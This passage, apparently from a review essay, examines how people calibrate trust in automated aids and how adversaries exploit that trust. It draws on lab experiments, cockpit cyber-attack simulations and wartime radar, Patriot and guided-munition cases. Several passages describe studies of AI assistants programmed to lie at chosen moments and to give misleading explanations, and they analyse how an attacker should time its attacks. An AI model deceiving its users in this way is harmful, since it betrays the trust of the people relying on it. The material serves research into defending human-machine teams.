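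Feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one that suddenly became unreliable after building a good record. Exercises work the same way. When umpires confirm that the aid was right on 190 of 200 tracks, the feedback is accurate, but it also makes the crew more likely to believe the aid's first wartime error.

The third experiment also tested a single line that stated an answer without reasons, which is closer to a label on a radar screen than an adviser that argues its case. The single line persuaded fewer people, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% of students accepted the wrong answer from a source that had been right before, and 6% accepted it from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Each group had only 39 to 61 students, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

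Students without feedback still caught some errors. In the first four conversations of that experiment, in which they were confident of most of their answers, the adviser persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But rejecting a false argument did not make them warier of the adviser in the fifth conversation. A radar operator might likewise overrule several odd labels, one at a time, and never conclude that the aid has become unreliable.

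An operator who never learns the outcomes can still notice how often the aid's label differs from his or her own judgement. Suppose the two make their errors independently and every track is either hostile or not. In the exercises they disagree on 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23% of tracks. Under the attack that cuts the aid's reliability to 50%, they disagree on half. To detect the drop from disagreements, the cumulative-sum test described earlier needs about 27 tracks that the operator has judged alone, compared with about 6 known outcomes. An operator who judges only one track in ten alone would need about 270 tracks in all.

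Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the colour task with 80 people recruited online and told them the right answer after every image. They expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it did not. Participants who started with the perfect aid reported more trust than those who started with the 50% aid, regardless of how reliable the aid was at the time. Their accuracy fell as the aid got worse, which suggests that they kept using it. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency and conclude that feedback alone is not enough to calibrate trust.

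The two sets of results are compatible. In most comparisons in the reasoning experiments, the advisers were always right or always wrong, which a person can learn from four cases. The colour task changed the aid's reliability by 10 points at a time, which takes dozens of cases to notice even for someone watching for it. The teams also measured different outcomes, as one recorded whether people changed their answers and the other asked whether they trusted the aid.

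*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), also published in *Human Factors*, varies how long people use an aid and how conspicuous its errors are. It assesses their estimates of the aid's reliability for calibration and for sensitivity, which is how far the estimates rise and fall with the aid's reliability. The students who classified ships were sensitive but not calibrated. The trust ratings in the colour task with feedback showed little sensitivity or calibration.

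### Whether people give up too slowly or too quickly

These experiments seem to conflict on whether people trust an aid too much or too little. The chess players and the users of the declining colour aid kept following bad advice. Hutchinson and colleagues' students kept doubting an aid that had become good again, and the colour-task participants with a perfect aid gained much less from it than they could have.

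Much of the disagreement disappears if people are slow both to lose trust and to regain it. In the reconstruction above, the students whose aid fell to 50% reliability still put it at 66% after 40 cases at that level. When its reliability then rose to 90%, they put it at only 79% after another 40 cases. The same slow learning explains both their overtrust during the bad spell and their undertrust afterwards. An experiment that ends during the bad spell will therefore suggest that people lose trust too slowly, while one that also tests recovery will suggest that they stay distrustful too long.

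Besides learning slowly, people react strongly but briefly to a single visible error. In the earlier memory experiment, wrong advice lowered trust by more than right advice raised it. An operator may therefore reject the next label or two after an obvious mistake but still be following the aid 20 tracks later. Measuring only the next response will show an overreaction, while averaging over 50 cases will show inertia.

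Task difficulty also matters because it affects whether people can tell when the aid is wrong. Someone with 1.2 seconds to judge a 51-to-49 mixture of colours can hardly tell, while someone classifying ships by written rules can check the aid's answers and use the rules instead. Radar operators probably fall between the two, closer to the ship task on a calm day and to the colour task in a raid.

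Expectations may also matter. Some of the ship-classifying students may have kept believing the 90% figure they heard at the start. The colour-task participants had heard that accuracy might vary, and some were ready to distrust an aid that was improving.

A crew can make more errors by returning to an aid too slowly than by abandoning it too slowly. Suppose the enemy attacks the aid for 20 tracks and then stops. An operator who accepts every label during the attack makes about 6 more errors than he or she would have made alone. If the operator then works without the aid for the next 200 tracks, although it is 95% reliable again, he or she makes about 30 more errors than with it. An enemy who can manage only a short attack might therefore want the crew to notice it. It is unknown whether real operators would avoid the aid for so long, because participants in most of these experiments must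 look at the aid's advice on every case, so they see some of its later good advice even if they no longer want it.

### Who took part

Most of these participants were students earning course credit or people recruited online for a few dollars. Holland and colleagues promised a bonus of two Canadian dollars for getting more than 70% of the images right, and dropped 59 of the 139 people they recruited, mostly because their unaided answers were close to guesswork. Hutchinson and colleagues excluded 20 students who seemed not to be engaged, leaving 240. Removing such people is reasonable, but the remaining participants may be more attentive than a tired crew on a night watch, and they had much less to lose.

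Liu also reanalysed two studies whose results suggest how professionals might differ from the public. In both, an AI adviser was wrong on 5 of 24 cases. In the first, 244 members of the public made judgements about art. On the five cases with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 34% afterwards. In the second, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgements in that field, and their accuracy on the cases with wrong advice fell only from 51% to 44%.

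The specialists were more stubborn in general, which doesn't mean they were better at spotting bad advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% in the art study. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art study. In the art study, people who best resisted wrong advice tended to gain least from right advice. A force that trains its operators to resist a spoofed aid could easily lose part of the aid's value in the same way.

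Ranes and colleagues found that Army aviators used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators seem to have been less cautious than the dermatologists, but each aviator worked on four tasks at once, while the dermatology study required one judgement at a time. If heavy workload explains the difference, a radar crew in a raid is more likely to behave like the aviators and keep using an aid after its reliability falls by 20 percentage points.

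## Experiments in which the aid is deliberately attacked

In the experiments described so far, researchers lowered an aid's reliability and usually left to chance which cases it got wrong. In a smaller set of studies, an opponent, played by the researchers or by a computer program, causes the failures and chooses when they happen. The opponent may want operators to accept false output, so that a hostile track passes as harmless, and in that case the errors should look normal. Or it may want operators to ignore or switch off a reliable aid, which requires errors they will notice. The radar operator then classifies 15 fewer tracks in 100 correctly for as long as the aid goes unused.

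### False output that operators accept

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 fly a desktop simulator while false signals affected three of its safety-related systems. In one flight, a false landing signal guided them along a path about 107 metres too high, towards a point too far down the runway, and no alarm sounded. Four pilots corrected their height by eye and landed. The other 26 abandoned the approach, on average at 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown.

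Many pilots said everything had seemed fine at first. The problem became more obvious when they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. These lights do not depend on the landing signal, so the attack did not affect them. Some pilots said that in very poor visibility they might not have noticed the problem until very late.

After abandoning the approach, eight pilots kept using the landing system's sideways guidance because they had worked out that only the vertical guidance was false. Another eleven could not identify the fault precisely and stopped using the system altogether. In Lee and See's terms, the eight had more specific trust, because they judged the two kinds of guidance separately.

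Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, told 22 pilots that their experiment concerned cockpit design. The pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator and had to turn left shortly before reaching a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round too early, as if the aircraft had already passed over it. Without a warning, six of the ten attacked pilots whose data were usable turned at the wrong place. All 11 pilots who were not attacked turned correctly.

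The researchers designed the problem to defeat about half of the pilots, so the six-in-ten figure does not measure how vulnerable pilots are in general. The groups also differed in experience, as the attacked group averaged about 6,060 flight hours and the other group 950. The result does show that experienced pilots can accept a false signal that looks like a familiar event. None of them considered a cyber-attack when trying to explain what they saw.

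A second source of evidence can expose false output that looks normal. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, proposed that drone operators help detect false satellite positions by working out the drone's location themselves. People are good at locating things by sight, and a false satellite signal does not alter the landmarks on the ground. The radar operator's own reading of the raw picture is useful in the same way, provided the enemy has not falsified that picture too.

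Feedback does not fully protect people from an opponent who adapts to them. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the players divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time for ten rounds. After that, a program used a model of how the players' trust changed to decide when the assistant should lie.

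The players saw the correct answer after every round, and on average they gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as its failures accumulated, but the attack still harmed the teams. It was most dangerous when the program used a statistical model that was fitted to players' behaviour and included only the last five rounds of past performance. An enemy with records of how crews respond to their aid could therefore time its attacks better than one without them. The experiment compared each team's scores before and after the attack began, so the measured effect of the lies may include the effects of other changes over the session.

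Some newer aids also explain their answers, and an opponent could falsify these explanations too. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 200 people made decisions with an AI that sometimes gave misleading explanations for wrong answers. Most participants based their decisions on the explanations, and the misleading ones did not substantially reduce their trust. An explanation from an attacked aid is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

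### Sound aids that operators switch off

In another flight that Smith and colleagues simulated, the collision-avoidance system reported aircraft that did not exist. This system first warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend, which they must do within seconds. All but one pilot followed the false instructions while the system was fully on, and 26 of the 30 eventually turned it down or off. Most first limited it to traffic warnings, after an average of 4.5 false instructions. Eleven ended the flight with it switched off.

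Several pilots said that they normally receive such an instruction once a year at most. They could therefore tell from the number of alerts that something was wrong, without knowing whether any single alert was true. A radar crew could use the same kind of evidence if it knew how many hostile labels its aid usually gives in an hour. This evidence would not help against an attack that suppresses hostile labels in a sector where the crew rarely sees any.

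The remaining attack set off a false ground-proximity alarm just before landing. On the first approach, 20 pilots climbed away, as their training requires in most conditions. Ten landed, seven of whom had judged the alarm false. Eleven of the 20 turned the system off before or during their second approach, and another did so on the third. None of these 12 would have trusted the system later in the flight. Most of them felt sure of their position over fairly flat ground, so it was reasonable to switch off an alarm that kept sounding. In mountains, switching it off would remove a protection they might need.

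The landing-signal attack set off no alarm, and pilots were close to the runway before they noticed it. The two alarm attacks disrupted the flights at once, but pilots soon recognised the alarms as false and then lost the use of a safety system. Smith and colleagues compared only three attacks, each on a different system, so other differences between the attacks may also matter. The pattern does fit the gauge experiment described earlier, in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to true ones.

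In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues tested which errors most reduce people's trust in a good aid. They asked 225 people recruited online to identify birds in 26 images. Each person chose a species, saw an AI's answer and then chose again. The AI was normally 96% accurate, but the researchers made it fail on five of the first 16 images. For some participants, these were images that a model had predicted people would feel sure about, and for others the researchers picked them at random. The AI made no errors on the last ten images.

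On those last ten images, people's final answers matched the AI's less often if its earlier errors had been on images people were likely to feel sure about. The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, though not quite significantly. There was no difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. How wrong the AI's answer looked did not matter either. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment does not show how much trust people lost compared with users of an AI that was never attacked.

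The procedure never revealed the correct answer, so people had to judge the AI mainly against their own answers. An error counts heavily in that comparison when the person is sure of being right. An opponent who wants a radar crew to abandon its aid would therefore gain most from wrong labels on easy tracks, while one who wants the crew to accept a false label would choose tracks the crew finds hard to judge. Two attacks that lower the aid's reliability equally could have opposite effects on trust, and a fall in average reliability does not show which kind of attack is under way.

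### What a warning changes

*Examining Pilot Response to Cybersecurity Events on the Flight Deck* divides a pilot's handling of an attack into three stages: believing that one could happen, detecting it and responding to it. A warning mainly affects the first stage. Gontar and colleagues tested the effect of a warning by having each pilot fly the approach once with it and once without. In the warned flight, an air traffic controller said that a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems, then allowed no further radio contact. The warning was false for the group that was not attacked.

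| Condition | Pilots who turned correctly | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 |
| Attack, true warning | 7 of 10 | 42 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 |
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 |

Across both groups, 15 of 21 pilots turned correctly with the warning and 15 of 21 without it. The warning seems to have helped three pilots who were under attack and harmed three who were not, but the groups were so small that neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

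The three pilots who went wrong after the false warning were probably distracted, since they saw no false needle movement that could have misled them. During the 25 seconds the researchers analysed, unattacked pilots spent about 60% of their looking time on basic flying instruments such as speed and height without a warning, and 39% with one. Pilots under an unannounced attack spent 35%. A false warning therefore drew attention away from these instruments almost as much as a real attack did.

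A true warning raised the share of correct turns by 30 percentage points and a false one lowered it by 27, so warnings like this one improve accuracy overall only if more than about 48% of them are true. This threshold is a very rough estimate, because it would have been about 58% if one more attacked pilot had failed after the warning.

For the radar operator, the net benefit of a warning depends on how the crew responds. If the crew switches off the aid, it loses 15 tracks in 100 when there is no attack and gains 30 in 100 when an attack has cut the aid's reliability to 50%. Switching off is therefore better on average if more than one warning in three is true. A crew that keeps the aid on but checks more of its labels would lose less from a false warning but also gain less from a true one.

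Gontar and colleagues deliberately made the warning in the experiment vague. Pilots said afterwards that they had wanted to know which parts of the aircraft were affected and what the consequences might be. The researchers recommend that warnings include the affected system, how certain the threat is and suggested responses. A more specific warning might let pilots keep using equipment that still works, as the eight pilots did with the landing system. The false warning did not significantly lower pilots' trust, but each pilot received only one, and the researchers expect repeated false warnings to make pilots start ignoring warnings.

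Smith and colleagues' pilots all knew they were in a study of cyber-attacks, though not which systems would fail or when. This may have made them readier to call an alarm false. Three of the 30 said that in a real aircraft they would have climbed in response to the ground alarm. The experiment included no true alarms, so it cannot show whether pilots who had learned to reject false ones would also have rejected a true one. Some of the pilots themselves warned that training for attacks must not teach crews to ignore or distrust their systems.

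Training may still improve detection. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* describes a half-day session in which eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers practised distinguishing real from false aircraft in a simulator. The results suggest the training made them significantly better at responding to attacks. However, the researchers scored how many attacks they identified, which does not show whether the controllers also began to doubt real aircraft. A fair test has to include enough normal cases to count false suspicions.

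### Why an attack and its user's trust belong in one analysis

Studies of attacks on AI usually test whether the machine can be fooled. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a person makes the final decision, an attack succeeds only if that person acts on the wrong output, and that whether they do depends on their trust, confidence and workload. Each error the person notices also lowers their trust, which makes later attacks less likely to work. Counting only the machine's errors can therefore overstate the harm from frequent attacks.

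To illustrate their argument, Fan and colleagues simulated ten decisions by a person who is right 90% of the time and relies on an AI that is right 80% of the time. The simulated person stopped following the AI when a running measure of trust fell below a threshold. Damage stopped increasing after two attacks. Of the ways they compared to time two attacks, attacking the first and last decisions did the most damage, because the AI's correct answers in between restored trust. Two attacks in a row did much less damage, because the person had already stopped relying on the AI by the second.

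These results come from a formula for trust, with no human participants, and they depend on the person being more accurate than the AI. Fan and colleagues also work out a simpler case with a single attack in ten decisions. The person accepts the attacked answer and, if it comes first, rejects the AI for the remaining nine decisions. With error rates of 0.10 for the person and 0.20 for the AI, an attack on the first decision leads to an average of 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9 errors, and an attack on the last leads to 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.8. The opponent does better by waiting, because until the attack the person relies on the less accurate AI.

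The answer reverses for the radar operator, who is right on 80% of tracks while the aid is right on 95%. If the operator stops using the aid after an attack, an attack on the first of ten tracks leads to an expected 1 + 9 × 0.20 = 2.8 errors, and an attack on the last to 9 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.45. If all tracks matter equally, the enemy therefore does more harm by discrediting the aid early than by deceiving the crew once at the end. Waiting becomes the better choice again if an error on the last track does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an error on any other.

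The assumption that one visible error ends all reliance is too strong for most people. In the ship-classification experiments, participants' estimates of the aid's reliability recovered after an error if correct answers followed. If the radar operator returned to the aid after three tracks, the early attack would cause about 1.9 errors. The last track would then need to matter only about 1.5 times as much as the others for the attacker to do better by waiting.

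### What these experiments leave out

Fan and colleagues also searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI model fail, from 2021 to 2025. After filtering by keywords and similarity of meaning, and then checking by hand, they found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. A list of this kind would miss much of the work in aviation and psychology, so the count describes neglect within machine-learning research. The experiments with human participants described in this section each include some of the conditions that a radar crew would face in war:

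| Experiment | Good record before the attack | What failed | When participants learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gontar and colleagues | Pilots' careers, from 140 to 23,000 flight hours | One beacon signal per attacked flight | After the last flight |
| Smith and colleagues | Pilots' careers | One safety system per flight | During the flight or soon after it |
| Lu and colleagues | None, as attacks fell among the first 16 images | Five images, some chosen for people's confidence | No step revealed it |
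| Musaffar and colleagues | Ten rounds at 75% | Rounds chosen by a program | After every round |

None of the four studies combines long experience of a particular aid working well, a sudden attack on selected cases, and many decisions with little feedback. The cockpit studies come closest to the first of these, because the pilots had used such equipment throughout their careers. But each pilot faced an attack on a given system in only one or two flights, so these studies measure first reactions better than learning. The participants in all four studies were civilian pilots, students or people recruited online.

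The missing experiment would take a lot of participants' time. Suppose participants spend ten seconds on each track and one track in ten is hostile. Giving each person 200 tracks with a 95% reliable aid, and then another 200 in which the aid fails on the 20 hostile ones, would take more than an hour. Each person could be surprised this way only once, because they would then know that the aid can be attacked.

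## Wartime cases, from 1943 to the 2020s

Wartime cases involve the practised operators and determined opponents that the experiments lack, but no one collected German radar operators' estimates of their radar's reliability after each track in 1943. Historians rely on interviews and intercepted radio traffic for what crews believed, and on aircraft losses or hit rates for how well they did. From these sources they can tell roughly what operators expected of an aid, what changed, how much of the change operators could see and how long they took to adapt.

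### Radar-reflecting strips over Hamburg

By 1943 German night fighters found British bombers largely by radar. Squadron Leader O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* describes a line of boxes of airspace, each about 20 miles wide. A long-range radar picked up an approaching bomber. Shorter-range Würzburg radars then gave its precise position and height, so that a controller on the ground could guide a fighter by radio to within sight of it. The fighters carried their own small radar, Lichtenstein, for the last few miles. Würzburgs also aimed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns.

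Operators could accept or reject an echo on any of these screens as a detection, and experience had taught them to accept it. British losses rose from about 2.5% of bombers per raid in early 1942 to about 5% that summer, partly because of these radars and partly because the nights were clear.

Britain had a cheap way, codenamed Window, to fill German radar screens with false echoes. A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, and a falling bundle of strips looks much like an aircraft on the screen. The Würzburg radar's wavelength was 53.5 cm and the Lichtenstein's was 61 cm, so strips about 27 cm long worked against both.

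According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* (2007), Window was ready by early 1942, but the government held it back for more than a year because Germany could copy it and blind Britain's radars. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, thought this foolish because he assumed, correctly, that the Germans already knew about such methods. Germany had tested its own strips in 1942, and the results so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, that he forbade further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. Winston Churchill approved the use of Window for July 1943, after the British had modified their radars to limit its effect.

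Because of Göring's ban, German operators went into battle without any preparation for an attack that their own side had tested the year before. The models of holding back an attack leave out this harm.

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. Their crews dropped 92 million strips, which O'Dell says produced radar echoes like those of 11,000 bombers. About 740 aircraft reached the city, so about one echo in 15 belonged to a bomber.

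German operators noticed immediately that something was wrong. One controller told his pilots that the enemy were reproducing themselves and that he could not direct anyone. A night-fighter crew saw more targets on its radar than could exist. According to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of the official RAF history, the radar-controlled searchlights waved about aimlessly and the guns fired heavily but inaccurately. Bomber Command lost 12 aircraft. It would have lost 57 at the loss rate of a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier.

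| Night | Target | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942, similar weather | Hamburg | 7.2% |
| 24–25 July 1943, first use of Window | Hamburg | 1.5% |
| 25–26 July | Essen | 3.7% |
| 27–28 July | Hamburg | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | Hamburg | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | Hamburg | 4.1% |
| 17–18 August | Peenemünde | 7% |
| 31 August–1 September | Berlin | 7.6% |
| 3–4 September | Berlin | 6.3% |

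The Berlin figures come from the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history. The Essen figure is calculated from the RAF history, and the other figures are O'Dell's.

In the learning models, how fast operators adapt depends on the number of known outcomes, but that number hardly mattered over Hamburg. A screen showing 15 times too many aircraft is obviously wrong, and nobody has to confirm which echoes are false. The crews noticed the failure within minutes but took weeks to recover, because noticing it did not give them another way to find a bomber in the dark.

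The table somewhat overstates the recovery. Thunderstorms probably brought down some of the bombers lost on 2–3 August, the moon helped the fighters over Peenemünde, and Berlin lies much deeper inside Germany than Hamburg. Even so, losses were back to around 7% within six weeks. According to RAF studies, a bomber force became ineffective at that rate.

The Germans recovered by using radar to follow the bomber stream instead of individual bombers. A single echo was now nearly worthless, but the cloud of strips as a whole still showed which way the bombers were going. Controllers began to broadcast a running commentary on the cloud's position, and fighter crews flew into the stream and searched by eye. Over the target, single-engined fighters attacked bombers that stood out against the fires and searchlights. An operator who had judged the radar simply reliable or unreliable would have missed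 that it could still track the stream.

The Canadian history quotes the radar operator of an experienced crew that was reluctant to adopt the new free-for-all. The crew first tried it over Berlin in late August, a month after Hamburg. The operator thought a newer crew, less set in its ways, would have been more willing. His crew shot down two bombers that night and saw about twenty in a short time, yet they disliked working among a mass of other aircraft. One crew's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that long practice with an aid can make people slow to give up the method built around it, even when they know the aid has failed and have seen the alternative work.

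New equipment took longer to introduce than new tactics. Most German night fighters did not have a radar on frequencies unaffected by Window until early 1944. The Würzburg radars that aimed the guns remained badly degraded, although they still worked when nothing interfered with them. On the night of 24–25 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the Window strips and the bombers, and radar-guided guns accounted for 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. Gun crews who had permanently given up on their radar would have missed that opportunity.

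### What the bomber crews could not see

British crews meanwhile had their own aids, and the Germans found ways to use these against them. Monica, a radar that beeped when an aircraft approached a bomber from behind, also beeped for other bombers, so crews disliked it. Boozer warned of German radar signals and sounded almost constantly as those radars multiplied. O'Dell reports that neither device reduced losses.

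H2S, a more useful radar, showed coastlines, rivers and towns on a screen in the bomber, and an addition called Fishpond showed aircraft approaching from below. Most crews kept H2S on for the whole flight. The Germans rebuilt a set from wreckage and developed receivers that could detect its signals from up to 60 miles away. They began fitting these receivers to fighters in November 1943. Another receiver homed in on Monica's signals. At least once, German ground stations were tracking the bombers when they were only 40 miles from the British coast.

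Despite this, H2S showed the ground as accurately as before, so crews saw nothing on the screen that would make them switch it off. Fishpond had a weakness that was just as hard to notice, because a German fighter with upward-firing guns could take up a position beneath a bomber and appear on the screen as another bomber in the stream.

Average losses over Germany rose from 4.1% in November 1943 to 6.3% in January 1944, but bad weather, German tactics and the choice of targets also affect losses, so the rise did not point to any particular aid. Most of the crews with the best evidence had died or been captured. The British learned of the Monica receiver and the new German fighter radar only in July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake.

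The side attacking an aid can have the same trouble learning what is happening. Oboe guided British aircraft to a target with radio signals from England. When the Germans began to jam it in January 1944, its hit rate fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British moved to new wavelengths but kept sending the old signal as a decoy, which deceived the Germans for more than six months.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

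The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose software classifies radar tracks as aircraft, ballistic missiles or other threats, and can fire with little human involvement. Its crews went to Iraq in 2003 expecting missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied.

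Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches engagements of two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles.

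The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published its findings on the Tornado's loss in 2004. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what it believed was self-defence. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter for Iraq. It also found that training had emphasised reacting quickly, firing early and trusting the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

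The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions about the system as a whole. According to MIT Technology Review, the Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and criticised the fact that operators had been trained to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, it wanted crews to take a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot's radar picture with those of other sensors.

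The problem with the identification aid had already shown up in peacetime exercises, but the crews' training continued to encourage trust in the system as a whole. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had built support for a robust fix.

Most alerts in the earlier case of a 95% reliable aid were false because real targets were rare, and in Iraq they were extremely rare. The Board observed that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over about 60 batteries, which gave the Patriots perhaps millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were one million such observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 100,000, it would raise ten false alerts, compared with about nine real Iraqi missiles. More than half of its missile alerts would then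 be false, even though it was right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time.

Some crews saw false tracks and doubted them. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot battery, describes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how the system showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, which left operators wondering what was real. Crews had little practice with false tracks. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list false targets among the things the simulators for one Patriot display did not cover.

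John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, studied the system for the Army for decades. His report *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. Hawley faults the developers for automating control without enough thought about what was left for the operator to do, and the Army for teaching crews to perform drills without making them expert enough to question the machine. On this view, telling crews to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because even a sceptical operator with one minute and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic has nothing to check the label against.

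The Patriot case shows that training can make crews rely heavily on an aid in conditions that suit it poorly, and that a crew under time pressure may act on a wrong label with fatal results. Because no enemy attacked the aid, the case cannot show how quickly crews would notice a deliberate attack. Investigators studied the false labels that led to a launch, but the number that crews correctly ignored is not public, so the share of false labels that operators accepted is unknown.

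In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, blamed poor training and coordination and described faults in the ship's equipment for identifying and tracking friendly aircraft. The case shows that identification aids can be degraded when a crew needs them, but it offers little evidence about trust. A crew that knows its equipment is faulty faces a different problem from one whose equipment is wrong without any sign of it.

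### Guided shells and bombs in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates entered before firing. It uses satellite positions together with an inertial system, which estimates the shell's position from its movements. Unlike the radar operator's aid, it gives the gun crew no label to accept or reject. The crew can only choose between firing this shell and firing an ordinary one, so relying on Excalibur means choosing to fire it. Reliability here means the share of Excalibur shells that hit.

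The break-even point therefore depends on price as well as accuracy. If a guided shell costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, and an ordinary shell hits one time in 50, the guided shell is the cheaper way to get a hit only when it hits more than 40% of the time. (These numbers are invented. Guided shells also save time and spare nearby buildings, which would lower the figure.)

In May 2024 The Washington Post revealed confidential Ukrainian assessments in which more than half of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10% did some months later. According to the assessments, Russian jamming of satellite signals caused the drop. According to Kyiv Post's summary of a New York Times report on the research, the study covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

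The August figure is much less certain than the January one. The hit rates depended on what observers saw, and according to the assessment, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many landed unobserved. If observers saw only half of the shells and 6% of those hit, the rate for all shells could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 53%. A rate near the top of that range is implausible, since Ukrainian commanders also described a collapse in accuracy, but the exact figure is unreliable.

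The reported costs also fit the hit rates poorly. The cost per successful strike rose by a factor of about 6, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, while the hit rate fell by a factor of about 9. If the price per shell was fixed, the two factors should be equal. The figures may cover different periods or count hits differently.

Gun crews could often see the misses, frequently through a drone, which made the change easy to detect. Six observed misses in a row happen less than 1% of the time if 55% of shells hit, but about 69% of the time if 6% hit. The cumulative-sum test that needed about six outcomes to detect the attack on the radar aid would need about eight observed shells here. A battery that sees every shell land could detect the drop in accuracy in a day or two of firing.

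Some units reacted quickly. An artillery commander in the 45th Brigade told The New York Times that his unit had stopped using Excalibur in early 2023, when the average hit rate was still about half. That average probably concealed large differences between places, because jamming affects only munitions that pass through the area a jammer covers. A crew facing a strong jammer could have been right to stop while another crew was right to continue. The unit also stopped because the shells needed time-consuming calculations and programming that ordinary shells did not.

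A miss does not show what caused it. Kyiv Post points out that the crews may have skipped programming steps, or that the target's coordinates or height may have been wrong. The reports also do not define a hit. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use satellite signals, and nobody has explained why. A crew can decide to stop firing a shell without knowing why it misses, but engineers need to know the cause to fix it. A crew that blames jamming for its own mistakes will keep making them with the next weapon.

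Crews may lose faith in a weapon on very little evidence. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of soldiers fighting for their lives that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." He was probably talking about a ground-launched version of a guided bomb that had failed in Ukraine. Taken literally, this means a crew would abandon a weapon if its first three shots missed. That would happen 83% of the time with a weapon that has a 6% hit rate, and 9% of the time with one that has a 55% hit rate.

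**JDAM bombs in Ukraine.** The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) kit turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming had lowered its success rate. Ukraine reported the problem, and improved guidance arrived in May. Russia then increased its jamming, and the hit rate reached its low point in July, although it stayed above 60% for much of the year. Ukraine kept using the bombs. A crew that abandoned the JDAM after the first bad weeks would have lost a weapon that later worked fairly well.

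The Ukrainian assessment reports misses from about 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Thomas Withington explains in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* that the bomb can land within about 5 metres of its target with a satellite signal, and within about 30 metres on its inertial system alone. Jamming should therefore make the bomb less accurate but still usable, so one explanation for the largest misses is spoofing.

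Another possible explanation is that the inertial system drifted. Kyiv Post notes that the 30-metre figure assumes a flight of no more than 100 seconds and a good starting position from the aircraft. Ukraine's extended-range version can glide for up to 80 km, which takes much longer, and its Soviet-designed jets may not have supplied a good enough starting position. The reported misses are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

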